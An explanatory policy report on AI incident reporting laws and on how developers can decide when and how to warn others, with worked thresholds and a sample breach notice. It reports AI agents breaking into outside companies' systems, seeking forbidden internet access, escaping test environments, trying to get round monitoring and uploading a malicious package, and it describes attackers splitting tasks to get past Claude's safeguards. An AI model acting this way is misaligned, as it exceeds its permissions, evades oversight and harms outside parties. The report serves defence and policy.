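Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that heard Snow, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the July incident. OpenAI opposed that bill, but in August 2026 it asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Mission Local's later account of the law still described the original thresholds. SB 53 provides for annual reviews of who counts as a frontier developer, but these need not consider what counts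 as an incident.

### Proposals for a federal duty

Two bills in the US House of Representatives would require reports without waiting for an injury.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, copies most of California's definition but drops the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause injury. The July breach would almost certainly qualify. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, the deadline is 72 hours, down from 15 days in the sponsors' June draft. The bill's definitions do not explain what "loss of control" means. If it covers every agent that exceeds its permissions in a test, the new office could receive dozens of reports from OpenAI alone.

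The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, Nathaniel Moran's June 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists more kinds of event. A developer would have seven days to notify the Secretary of Commerce once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has occurred. These events include a model trying to gain unauthorised access to systems, a credible attempt to steal model weights, and capabilities that could materially help with cyberattacks or weapons. The bill would also cover near misses, but only where luck or a third party, rather than the developer's safeguards, prevented serious harm. This limit would reward effective safeguards and keep routine near misses out of the reports.

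On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders found agents using an internal server to reach other machines. If that gave them a reasonable belief that a model was seeking unauthorised access, Moran's bill would have required a report by 4 July, a week before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI could have invoked the bill's exception for behaviour that arises solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it. That defence would have been weaker for the forbidden internet access that another team saw around 26 May, because the agents had begun seeking access during training. A report would have told the Commerce Department that there was a problem, though it would not itself have warned Hugging Face.

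Neither bill is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two committees on 23 July and lists no further action by September. In November, *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) still described a reporting regime as something Congress could plausibly create.

Federal legislation might also weaken the state duties. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want one national standard for reporting. A Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would also override state AI laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand until Congress passes such a law.

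California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as SB 53. Developers can then meet the state's reporting requirement by following the federal rule. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes a similar power in New York.

### Whether sharing creates a duty to report

Under SB 53, whether an event must be reported depends on what happened, so telling another company about a near miss cannot turn it into a critical safety incident. The Frontier Model Forum's worry that voluntary sharing could accidentally create a duty to report is therefore mostly misplaced.

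Sharing can create evidence of when the reporting deadline began to run. SB 53 counts from discovery, and Moran's bill would count from reasonable belief. A message telling another developer that "our agents have reached an outside network" is dated evidence of both. A company that shares early and then takes a month to decide whether the event was reportable will have trouble explaining the delay. But its internal emails would probably also show when it knew, so not sharing offers little protection.

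A warning may also create a reporting duty for whoever receives it. If a developer tells a European hospital that an agent has copied patient records, the hospital is now aware of a breach and has 72 hours under the GDPR to notify the data protection authority.

The Forum's concern would be stronger under a broad federal law. Moran's bill would require companies to report many of the vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities covered by the Forum members' agreement, so companies might stop writing down observations that they now pass on informally. To try to prevent this, the bill would bar the use of a report as evidence against the company that filed it, though the company would still be liable if someone proved the underlying conduct from other sources. This protection would cover reports to the Commerce Department but not warnings that a developer sends to another company.

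## Choosing the events that trigger voluntary sharing

Existing laws leave out most near misses and seldom require a developer to warn a company that the developer's system has attacked, so developers have to decide which of these events to share. If they share too few, other companies learn about a threat only when it reaches them, but companies stop reading the notices if there are too many. Participants in a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025 said reporting laws have the same difficulty, because they can miss early warning signs or produce too much noise depending on how they define an incident. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises the meeting, recommends compulsory reports of severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings. Its recommendations had notable support but not a consensus, and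 they do not specify which early warnings are worth sending.

Developers can borrow ideas from regulators of public health, banking and aviation, who have faced similar choices for years. Some events go on a list and trigger sharing whatever the harm. Others trigger it only above a set level of severity, or when several have the same cause. Near misses and abnormal changes in a steady rate need separate rules.

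### Events to share whatever the harm

The clearest model is the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on which outbreaks a country must report. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, explain that countries must always report four diseases: smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype. For any other outbreak, officials answer four questions:

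- Is it serious?
- Is it unusual?
- Could it spread internationally?
- Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours, even if it hasn't confirmed the cause. The list saves officials from debating the obvious cases, and the questions cover diseases that nobody thought to list.

For AI, Gomez and colleagues propose three trigger events. The first is a model giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is the theft of a dangerous model's weights, unless the developer has confirmed that it contained the theft. The third is a developer's inability to confirm that it can correct or shut down a system or network of agents. In all three cases, there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without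 intervention, and no single party can see both the risk and the harm.

These triggers are meant for an international response, so a developer's own list should be longer, and it should not depend on whether the developer has lost control. When Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on a hacking campaign run through Anthropic's Claude Code, they concluded that Anthropic had kept control because it could disrupt the campaign. OpenAI could probably have stopped its agents at any point during the July breach, had it known what they were doing. By the same reasoning, the breach might not have met the loss-of-control trigger even while agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. A better trigger for sharing is that an agent has acted on an outside system without permission. The developer can check its own network logs for this without having to define "control".

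The WHO's questions also adapt well to companies in place of countries. The activity OpenAI's responders found on 27 June was certainly unusual, and agents that were already moving between machines could plausibly reach another company's. Two yes answers would have been enough to trigger a notice, even if nobody was sure how serious the activity was. However, these questions are easier to answer for someone who knows what happened in July than they were for the staff on call.

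### What developers have promised to tell governments

Some developers already have notification triggers that don't depend on harm, but these are based on a model's capabilities rather than its actions. According to the Future of Life Institute's late 2025 comparison of company commitments, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said that the company "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs stronger protections than ASL-2, one of its graded safety standards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework made a more conditional promise. If a model reached a "critical capability level" and posed an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety, the company would "aim to share relevant information" with the appropriate authorities where this would help safety.

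Anthropic's promise is easier to hold the company to because it depends on one decision that Anthropic has to make anyway, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on what counts as unmitigated, material and helpful. Neither promise, as the institute quotes it, has a deadline, and neither would clearly have required a call to the government about agents that had broken into another company.

The institute found no commitment to notify governments at OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported in the institute's survey that it had a 24-hour communication protocol and named contacts at government agencies for particular risks, such as biological and cyber threats. These arrangements would save time in an emergency, but they don't establish which events would lead Z.ai to use them. Companies revise these documents, so a drafter should check the current versions before relying on them.

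### Severity levels

Events that are not on the list need a measure of how bad they are. The EU's DORA rules for financial firms contain unusually exact ones. Firms assess the number of clients affected, the duration, the geographical spread, any data losses, the importance of the service and the economic impact. According to Gomez and colleagues, an incident is "major" if it affects a critical service and meets thresholds such as these:

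- it affects more than 10% of clients, or more than 100,000 of them;
- it lasts more than 24 hours;
- it affects two or more EU member states;
- it costs more than €100,000.

An engineer on night duty can check several of DORA's thresholds without knowing who the attacker is or whether anyone was hurt. The July breach would have passed the duration threshold on its second day. The economic threshold is also thousands of times lower than the $1 billion in SB 53, so DORA's thresholds are a better starting point for voluntary sharing.

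Financial thresholds don't suit every harm that AI can cause. Gomez and colleagues therefore use a five-level scale from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They set the threshold for international escalation at "severe". A developer that only wants to warn its peers confidentially could start at "substantial", meaning harm significant enough to need intervention. However, the scale's designers intended it for classifying incidents after they happen, and in the repository's comparison, a language model's severity ratings differed from people's 20% of the time.

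A developer needs only as many levels as it has different actions to take, so more levels are not necessarily better. In 2018, the humanitarian agencies that jointly respond to disasters replaced their three levels of emergency with a single decision on whether to scale up.

The severity of an incident is usually unknown early on, so Gomez and colleagues recommend rating it by the worst outcome consistent with the first reports and lowering the rating later if the evidence allows. They borrow the argument from environmental economics that when damage may be permanent, it is worth giving something up to keep the option of acting on better information. A company that starts with a low rating may learn the true severity too late to act. The approach is only practical once someone has confirmed that an event took place, because almost any unexamined alert could be a catastrophe in the worst case.

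Nuclear regulators separate severity from the decision to notify. A country must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency about any accident whose radiation could cross a border, even if the accident is mild at home. Regulators use the seven-level scale of nuclear events to inform the public. An AI developer could similarly warn any company that an incident may have reached, and use the severity level to decide what to tell everyone else.

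### Clusters with one cause

Severity thresholds miss a campaign of many small events unless someone counts the events together. DORA requires firms to check every month for incidents with the same apparent cause and to count together those that fall within a rolling six-month period.

Gomez and colleagues suggest shorter periods for AI. Incidents that share a technical cause, such as the same model or server, would count together if they occur within about 30 days. The period would be about 60 days for incidents in a similar setting, such as conversations with companion chatbots, and about 90 days when different models develop the same behaviour. Shared infrastructure tends to produce failures quickly, whereas a pattern across several companies takes longer to notice.

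Thirty days may be too short. OpenAI's two sightings of the agents' message board, around 26 May and on 27 June, were about 32 days apart. A strict 30-day limit would have treated them as separate events, while DORA's six-month limit would have joined them. The researchers had the same problem with a Russian influence campaign, because investigators linked its parts months or years after they happened. The researchers also note that their categories have no place for incidents linked only by a shared adversary. For events on its own systems, a developer could use six months, since searching old incident records takes little effort.

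A single developer can reliably match only technical causes, and it cannot see when another company's model has started to behave in the same way. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest that developers exchange summary figures on the kinds of incident they see and how often each occurs. This wouldn't require them to share details of their models.

### Near misses

A near miss is worth sharing if it could have been severe and could happen to someone else, the two conditions that Gomez and colleagues use. In January 2026, for instance, researchers at the security company Wiz got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. They found about 35,000 e-mail addresses and 1.5 million tokens that gave access to agents' accounts, some of which could make payments. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing about it. The known harm was small,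 but other platforms for agents could easily have had the same weakness.

Moran's bill would exclude near misses that the developer's own safeguards stopped, and a voluntary rule could do the same. It is often hard to tell whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm, so the simplest test is whether the developer's safeguards had already failed when something else prevented the harm.

Aviation has the most experience with near misses. Under international rules, investigators examine accidents and incidents only to prevent others, not to apportion blame. Gomez and colleagues consider this principle essential to getting enough reports to learn from. AI developers have no equivalent protection, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives them a reason not to volunteer their mistakes. They are more likely to share a near miss if the notice only has to describe how the failure happened and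 how to fix it.

### Abnormal change in a steady rate

Some harms occur continuously, so their occurrence alone cannot serve as a trigger. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If every such case triggered a notice, the company would send notices constantly, but excluding these cases entirely would leave outsiders unaware when the problem got worse.

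Banks have the same problem with fraud, which causes losses every day. They set a normal range and escalate when losses leave it. An AI developer could do this with alerts from its monitoring tools. Suppose a tool raises an average of 40 independent alerts a day. The standard deviation, a measure of the usual daily variation, is then the square root of 40, or about 6. A day with 60 or more alerts is over three standard deviations above the average and would happen by chance less than once a year.

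Real alerts are rarely independent, because one badly configured test can produce dozens. A new model can also change the normal rate overnight. If alerts increase slowly, the company may come to treat each new level as normal, so it should compare each week with a fixed earlier period as well as with the week before.

Comparing companies is harder. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for this in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. OpenAI counted users rather than conversations, and the two companies were looking for different things. Until they agree on definitions, each can use its own figures to spot changes but not to compare itself with the other.

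### Testing the triggers on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues combined most of these triggers into a sequence of eight criteria selected from 27 candidates. They left out the intentions of whoever caused the incident because responders can rarely establish them early. That seems right, given how long it took to identify the intruder at Hugging Face.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | If not, discard |
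| 2. Is the system within the scope of the rules? | If not, discard |
| 3. Has one of the three listed events occurred? | If so, escalate |
| 4. Is the incident part of a pattern? | If so, assess the cluster as one incident |
| 5. Is there harm in a recognised category, and is it severe or catastrophic? | If so, escalate |
| 6. Does containing its spread across borders, or responding to it, need international coordination? | If so, escalate; some lesser cases lead to an alert |
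| 7. Does permanent harm have consequences in other countries? | If so, escalate |
| 8. Was it a serious near miss that could happen elsewhere? | If so, alert; if not, discard |

"Escalate" means mobilising an international response. "Alert" means passing on information or offering support, so it is the closest of the three outcomes to voluntary sharing. "Discard" means no international action, though a company or national authority may still respond.

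The ten test cases came out as follows.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Spread across at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Moltbook exposed its database | Alert | Near miss that could happen elsewhere |
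| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| A coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Could become severe if many agents did it |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
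| OpenAI allegedly did not alert police to violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated material | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| A linked Russian network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe combined harm |

The Canadian case shows why a developer should not adopt these criteria unchanged. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over violent activity but concluded that the evidence did not meet its threshold for a credible and imminent risk. An international body that handles AI incidents can reasonably ask whether AI caused the attack, but for voluntary sharing it matters more that the developer had information someone else could have used.

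The team also applied its criteria inconsistently. As written, the second criterion excludes no field of use, yet the researchers discarded the military case as out of scope after giving it the highest severity estimate. Under the first criterion, a case stays open if AI's role is uncertain, but they discarded the ricin plot even though nobody had established whether the suspect used AI. They then suggested possibly adding a "hold for investigation" category. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the Grok images escalated because of their severity or their spread. Responders in the middle of an incident will probably have more trouble applying the criteria than the designers, who had no deadline to meet.

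From the walkthrough and a comparison with existing laws, Gomez and colleagues identify three ways in which rules miss incidents, and add a fourth in their shorter paper on the same tests:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** The developer may never see any.
- **Assessing each incident alone.** One fake image may cause limited harm, while millions of them affect a whole population.
- **Using legal terms that nobody can test quickly.** An engineer cannot decide in an hour whether an incident infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".
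- **Expecting a single event.** Psychological harm among chatbot users has no clear start, so a rule designed for sudden events may never take effect.

Agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand would fix the problem with the legal terms. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, also recommend working out who can observe each stage of an incident, and when. A trigger cannot work if it depends on facts that only the victim's doctor will know.

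The test has limits beyond the small number of cases. The researchers chose the ten cases to cover different risks and difficult boundaries, so they are not typical of what a developer sees. Two belong to the same Russian operation. Most importantly, all ten were serious enough for the team to select and none was a routine false alarm, so the test cannot show how many false alarms the criteria would produce.

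### How likely a threat must be before sharing it

Developers need to share information before they are certain, or it will come too late, but sharing every suspicion would waste people's time. How confident they should be depends on how the benefit of a correct warning compares with the harm of a mistaken one.

Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *B* the benefit of sharing it if it is, and *C* the cost of sharing it if it is not. Both are relative to saying nothing. Sharing gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so its average value is:

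*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

Sharing is worthwhile when this is above zero, which means when:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose the benefit of sharing a real threat is 20. The harm from a mistaken confidential notice to another security team might be 1, since someone spends an afternoon checking logs. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 5%. The harm from a mistaken public notice might be 10, because thousands of customers change their passwords unnecessarily and the company's reputation suffers. That raises the threshold to 10/30, or about 33%. These values are illustrative. Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters, so people who draft a protocol don't have to put a dollar value on either. They only have to agree on roughly how many mistaken notices they would accept for one correct warning.

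The formula also explains why some events belong on a list. If the benefit of sharing news of stolen weights is 1,000 and the harm from a mistake is still 1, the threshold is about 0.1%. Any credible suspicion will exceed that, so there is no need to debate the probability.

Waiting is sometimes better than either sharing immediately or staying silent. The same evidence can justify warning another security team now but investigating before warning the public. Suppose the threat has a 30% chance of being real, and a day's investigation would settle the matter but reduce the benefit of a warning from 20 to 15. Suppose also that a false alarm does harm of 1 if the notice is confidential and 10 if it is public. Waiting is worth 0.3 × 15, or 4.5. Sending a confidential notice immediately is worth 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 1, or 5.3, so the developer should send it. Sending a public notice immediately is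 worth 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10, or −1, so the developer should wait for the investigation before deciding whether to send it.

The calculation assumes that the developer counts benefits to other people. If it counts only its own benefit, say 1 against a cost of 1, its threshold rises from 5% to 50%. Gomez and colleagues observe that AI developers are usually the first to see a hazard and have the least incentive to report it. Companies should therefore agree on the ratio of benefit to cost before an incident.

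### The volume problem

Even a 5% threshold is hard to reach when real threats are rare. Suppose 8 of a developer's 400,000 test runs contain an event worth sharing. Its detector catches 95% of real events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. On average, it will catch 7.6 of the 8 real events and raise about 4,000 false alarms, so a flagged run has only about a 0.2% chance of containing a real event.

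A second review changes this considerably. Suppose reviewers examine every flagged run, and they too recognise 95% of real events and wrongly pass 1% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent of the detector's, the numbers fall as follows:

| Stage | Real events remaining | False alarms remaining | Chance that a remaining flag is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 7.6 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
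| Second review | 7.2 | 40 | 15% |
| Third review | 6.9 | 0.4 | 94% |

After the second review, the flags meet the 5% threshold for a confidential notice but not the 33% threshold for a public one. After the third, they meet both. Some real events are also lost at each review, and by the end more than one of the original eight is missing.

At 15 minutes per flag, the second review would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work. Reviewers would also have to reject more than 96% of the false alarms for a flag that passes review to have a 5% chance of being real. If they wrongly passed 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 400 would remain and that chance would be under 2%. Reviewers are unlikely to be accurate enough if they read the same summary that misled the detector, so they should look at different evidence, such as network records.

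Another solution is to search a smaller set of runs. If only 4,000 of the 400,000 runs contacted an outside system, and all 8 real events were among them, the detector would produce about 40 false alarms in that group. Each flag would have a 16% chance of being real before anyone reviewed it. This is another reason to prefer triggers based on something the developer can observe directly, such as a connection to another company's server.

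Actual volumes may be even larger. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had behaved in ways outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping test environments, creating message boards, hijacking websites and trying to get round monitoring. The companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small rate of misbehaviour produces many cases. The figures come from unnamed sources, who expected the total to grow.

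These episodes differ from the false alarms in the calculation because the models probably did misbehave in most of them. But some occurred in tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, some attempts failed, and most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The results also depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 5.5, the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but it could not complete the tasks any other way. More accurate detection would not greatly reduce the number of such episodes. The developer has to sort them by consequence, sharing the harmless majority as rates and sending individual notices only for episodes that meet another trigger.

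The sorting is urgent because a few of the episodes affected outsiders. Mills lists a leak of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, a breach of an Australian government website and attempts to hack US government sites. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". If reviewers start with the runs that contacted outside systems, the company can warn the people who need it before reading everything else.

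### Attaching confidence and time limits

The developer is usually unsure whether a listed event happened, whereas after a near miss it knows what happened but not whether another company has the same weakness. The threshold should apply to whichever of these is uncertain. The values below are illustrative and cover confidential notices to other developers, with the harm from a mistaken notice set at 1.

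| Trigger | Open question | Benefit if real | Probability needed | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed event | Did it happen? | 100 | 1% | 24 hours |
| Severity level | Has the harm reached that level? | 20 | 5% | 72 hours |
| Cluster | Do the events have the same cause? | 9 | 10% | One week after the monthly check |
| Near miss | Could it happen at another company? | 4 | 20% | 30 days |
| Change in a rate | Is the change more than chance? | 1 | 50% | 30 days |

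The time limits are shorter where a warning loses its value faster. News of stolen weights is most useful on the first day, while a lesson from a near miss will still be useful a month later. A company that the incident may have affected should be told sooner than any of these limits require, since an intruder may still be in its systems.

The time limit should start when any employee first sees the event. A limit that depended on what OpenAI's incident-response leaders knew would not have started in early July, because they did not yet know about the agents' message board.

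## Sending indicators to affected parties, other companies and governments

Once an event meets a trigger for sharing, the developer should contact the affected party first, because its staff can do the most to limit the damage. The developer should then tell the companies whose accounts, servers or software the attacker used, then other AI developers, and finally governments and sharing centres. If lives are at risk, the developer should alert the police or another emergency service at the same time as the affected party. Legal reports have their own deadlines and shouldn't delay any of these messages.

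The order of calls matters most at night, when one person may have to make them all. That person also needs the right contacts. A general support address is a poor choice because a warning can wait behind billing questions. Before testing agents, a developer can collect emergency contacts for the companies its agents are most likely to reach, such as code repositories, model hosts and cloud providers. For anyone else, a national cyber response team may be able to supply a contact.

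### What the message should contain

The recipient needs to know what happened, whether it is still happening and what to do in the next hour. An explanation of why an agent misbehaved can wait. In an invented example, a developer called Alder AI finds that one of its agents has entered a file store that seems to belong to a company called Birch Health.

> Subject: TLP:AMBER – Alder AI agent probably entered your file store – please reply by 16:30 UTC
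>
> This message is marked TLP:AMBER. You may also share it with firms that provide your security, with patients whose files are involved, and with any authority.
>
> Between 09:12 and 11:40 UTC today, 3 March, one of our AI agents entered a file store that we think is yours. We are about 80% confident, based on the file names. The agent was taking part in an internal test and had no permission to contact outside systems.
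>
> We stopped the agent at 13:55 UTC. We do not know whether it created other ways into your systems.
>
> Please look for:
> - connections from 203.0.113.24
> - logins by the account "svc-backup"
> - new files with names that begin "handoff_"
>
> The agent listed about 2,300 files and downloaded 14, whose names we attach. We have isolated the copies and will not open them.
>
> Please cancel the password for "svc-backup" now, and keep all logs from 1 March onwards.
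>
> By 16:30 UTC, please tell us:
> 1. Who is your contact for this incident?
> 2. Do you see this activity, or any that we have missed?
> 3. May we pass the indicators to other companies without naming you?
>
> To check that this message is genuine, call the security number on our website and quote case 0417. We will send an update by 20:00 UTC, even if we have learned nothing new.

Alder admits that the intruder was its own agent. If it reported only "suspicious activity", as its lawyers might prefer, Birch would waste time looking for a criminal who wants money and wouldn't know that Alder has logs of what the agent did. Giving a confidence of 80% lets Alder send the warning before it has proved who owns the file store.

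The message names the account but leaves out the password, which anyone who intercepted the message could use. If the agent might have reached Birch's e-mail, Alder should phone instead. The case number lets a careful recipient check that the notice is real before acting on it, since criminals can send fake breach notices.

The second question may be the most valuable part for Alder. Hugging Face's reply to a warning about stolen credentials was how OpenAI learned that its agents had probably caused the July breach.

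Alder should adapt the message for its other recipients:

| Recipient | Include | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Affected party | Everything known about its own systems | Names of other affected parties |
| Owner of a service or software the agent used | The account or flaw involved, with times | The affected party's data |
| Other AI developers | How the agent got round its controls and how to detect the same behaviour | The affected party's name, unless it agrees |
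| Government | Scale, likely consequences and any help needed | Personal data that does not help explain the threat |

### Saying how far a message may travel

Companies hold back useful details when they don't know where a message will end up. Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels show how far a recipient may share information. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, published the current version, 2.0, in August 2022. The definitions below follow FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, and the examples continue the Alder case.

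| Label | Who may see the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | A suspicion that someone at Birch helped the agent |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A flaw in Birch's systems that it has not yet fixed |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know | The first warning to Birch |
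| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | The agent's behaviour, described for other developers |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public notice |

Several of the labels' definitions could slow the response to an AI incident. "Clients" means people or organisations that receive cybersecurity services from the recipient. Birch's patients are not clients in this sense, so Birch could not forward an ordinary TLP:AMBER message to them. Under the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), Birch also could not forward it to the outside firm that runs its security. Birch would need the sender's permission, which could take hours to get during an incident. Alder avoids this delay by giving permission at the top of the message.

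TLP:RED is usually a bad choice for an urgent warning, because the person who receives it can't tell the colleague who would block the connection. If the sender of a TLP:GREEN warning doesn't specify a community, recipients should assume it means cybersecurity professionals, so a developer that also wants to reach AI safety researchers needs to name them. Callers should begin with the label, because CISA advises listeners to treat unlabelled speech as TLP:CLEAR.

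TLP is not legally binding and does not override freedom-of-information laws. A sender that wants the option to sue over a leak needs a signed agreement, but waiting for signatures would defeat the purpose of an urgent warning. The labels control only who may see the information, so a recipient barred from forwarding a document can still use the information to protect others, for instance by blocking an address for its subsidiaries.

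### Formats that computers can read

A security team can type a few indicators into its monitoring tools by hand, but sharing thousands requires a format the tools can read. *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX)*, from the standards body OASIS, describes a standard language for threat intelligence that both people and machines can read. A STIX record can contain signs of malicious activity, such as file hashes and domain names, and context about how the attacker operates. For the Alder incident, a record might hold the agent's network address, the hours when the agent used it, a description of the agent's behaviour and Alder's confidence in this information.

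Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information (TAXII) is the protocol that moves these records between organisations. The sender puts them on a server, and each recipient's software collects them over an ordinary web connection. OASIS (2021) announced the current versions, STIX 2.1 and TAXII 2.1, in July 2021.

That was 13 months before TLP:AMBER+STRICT existed. FIRST lets the designers of automated systems decide how to apply TLP, so Alder should check that its partners' software recognises the newer label before relying on it. Otherwise, a record meant for one organisation could go to all of its clients.

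Automatic sharing also spreads mistakes quickly. Agents often run on rented cloud servers, and an address that an intruder used on Tuesday may belong to a pharmacy by Friday, so each address should have an expiry date. Descriptions of behaviour stay useful for longer. In the example, the files with names beginning "handoff_" would help Birch find the agent even if it had changed its address several times.

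### What AI companies share with one another

The agreement that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025 is the main known channel between leading AI developers. It covers three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including indicators and the people behind the attempts;
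- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the ability to act autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum lets members use the information they receive for nine purposes: threat detection, safer model development, incident response planning, evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal guidance, monitoring, and finding vulnerabilities in their own systems. These limits make it harder for a company to exploit a rival's disclosures commercially, which should make rivals more willing to admit problems.

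None of the nine uses clearly covers warning an outsider. Suppose Alder were a member and told the others that its agents were attacking hospitals. Another member that recognised a hospital in the indicators might have to ask permission before warning the hospital. A developer that joins the agreement should settle this beforehand, for example with a standing permission to warn anyone in immediate danger.

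*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols through the channel. The Forum credits these exchanges with improving members' safety and security but does not describe any particular improvement. It has published summaries of the agreement but not the text. It also has not said how many notices members have sent, how quickly they sent them, or whether any member only receives them, so outsiders can't tell whether the channel is busy or used only occasionally by a few companies.

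Smaller companies have no direct access to the information shared through the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricted sharing to member firms, and the February update described a planned trial with outsiders, "starting with other frontier AI companies". Hugging Face was not a member when OpenAI's agents broke in. A start-up that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model would probably get access even later, though it may have only one security engineer and need more help.

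The clearest example of rivals sharing information concerns adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a more powerful one without permission. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. By April of that year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect these attempts. This was relatively easy because all three were victims and could warn rivals without admitting a mistake. News that a developer's own agent has escaped is much more embarrassing, so the companies' willingness to share information about distillation is weak evidence that they would share news of an escape.

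### How developers have told outsiders

Anthropic responded to an espionage campaign in 2025 in roughly the order recommended above. *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes a group probably linked to China that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations that September. The targets included technology and financial companies, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. According to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners.

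Anthropic published its public account in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Critics complained that it listed no network addresses or file hashes, so defenders elsewhere had little to search for. The report was more useful on behaviour, describing how the attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks and adopted false identities to get past Claude's safeguards. Other developers could look for both tactics.

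Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates misuse by outsiders. A company is less likely to have a routine for when its own model breaks into someone else's systems, and several needed one in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Meta confirmed a similar intrusion into one company, which CNN reported in August. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, which The Indian Express reported in September.

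In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anyone who downloaded the package could be at risk, and the repository's operator is far better placed than Anthropic to find them. A notice to an operator should therefore ask it to remove the package and warn everyone who downloaded it. After an intrusion into three companies, each company should receive a separate message with only the details that concern it.

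Public confirmations are also a poor measure of how well a developer treated the affected companies. The time between the developer's discovery of the incident and its first call to them matters most to those companies. Developers should publish the times of the discovery and the first call when they disclose an incident, so that others can compare them.

### Governments and sharing centres

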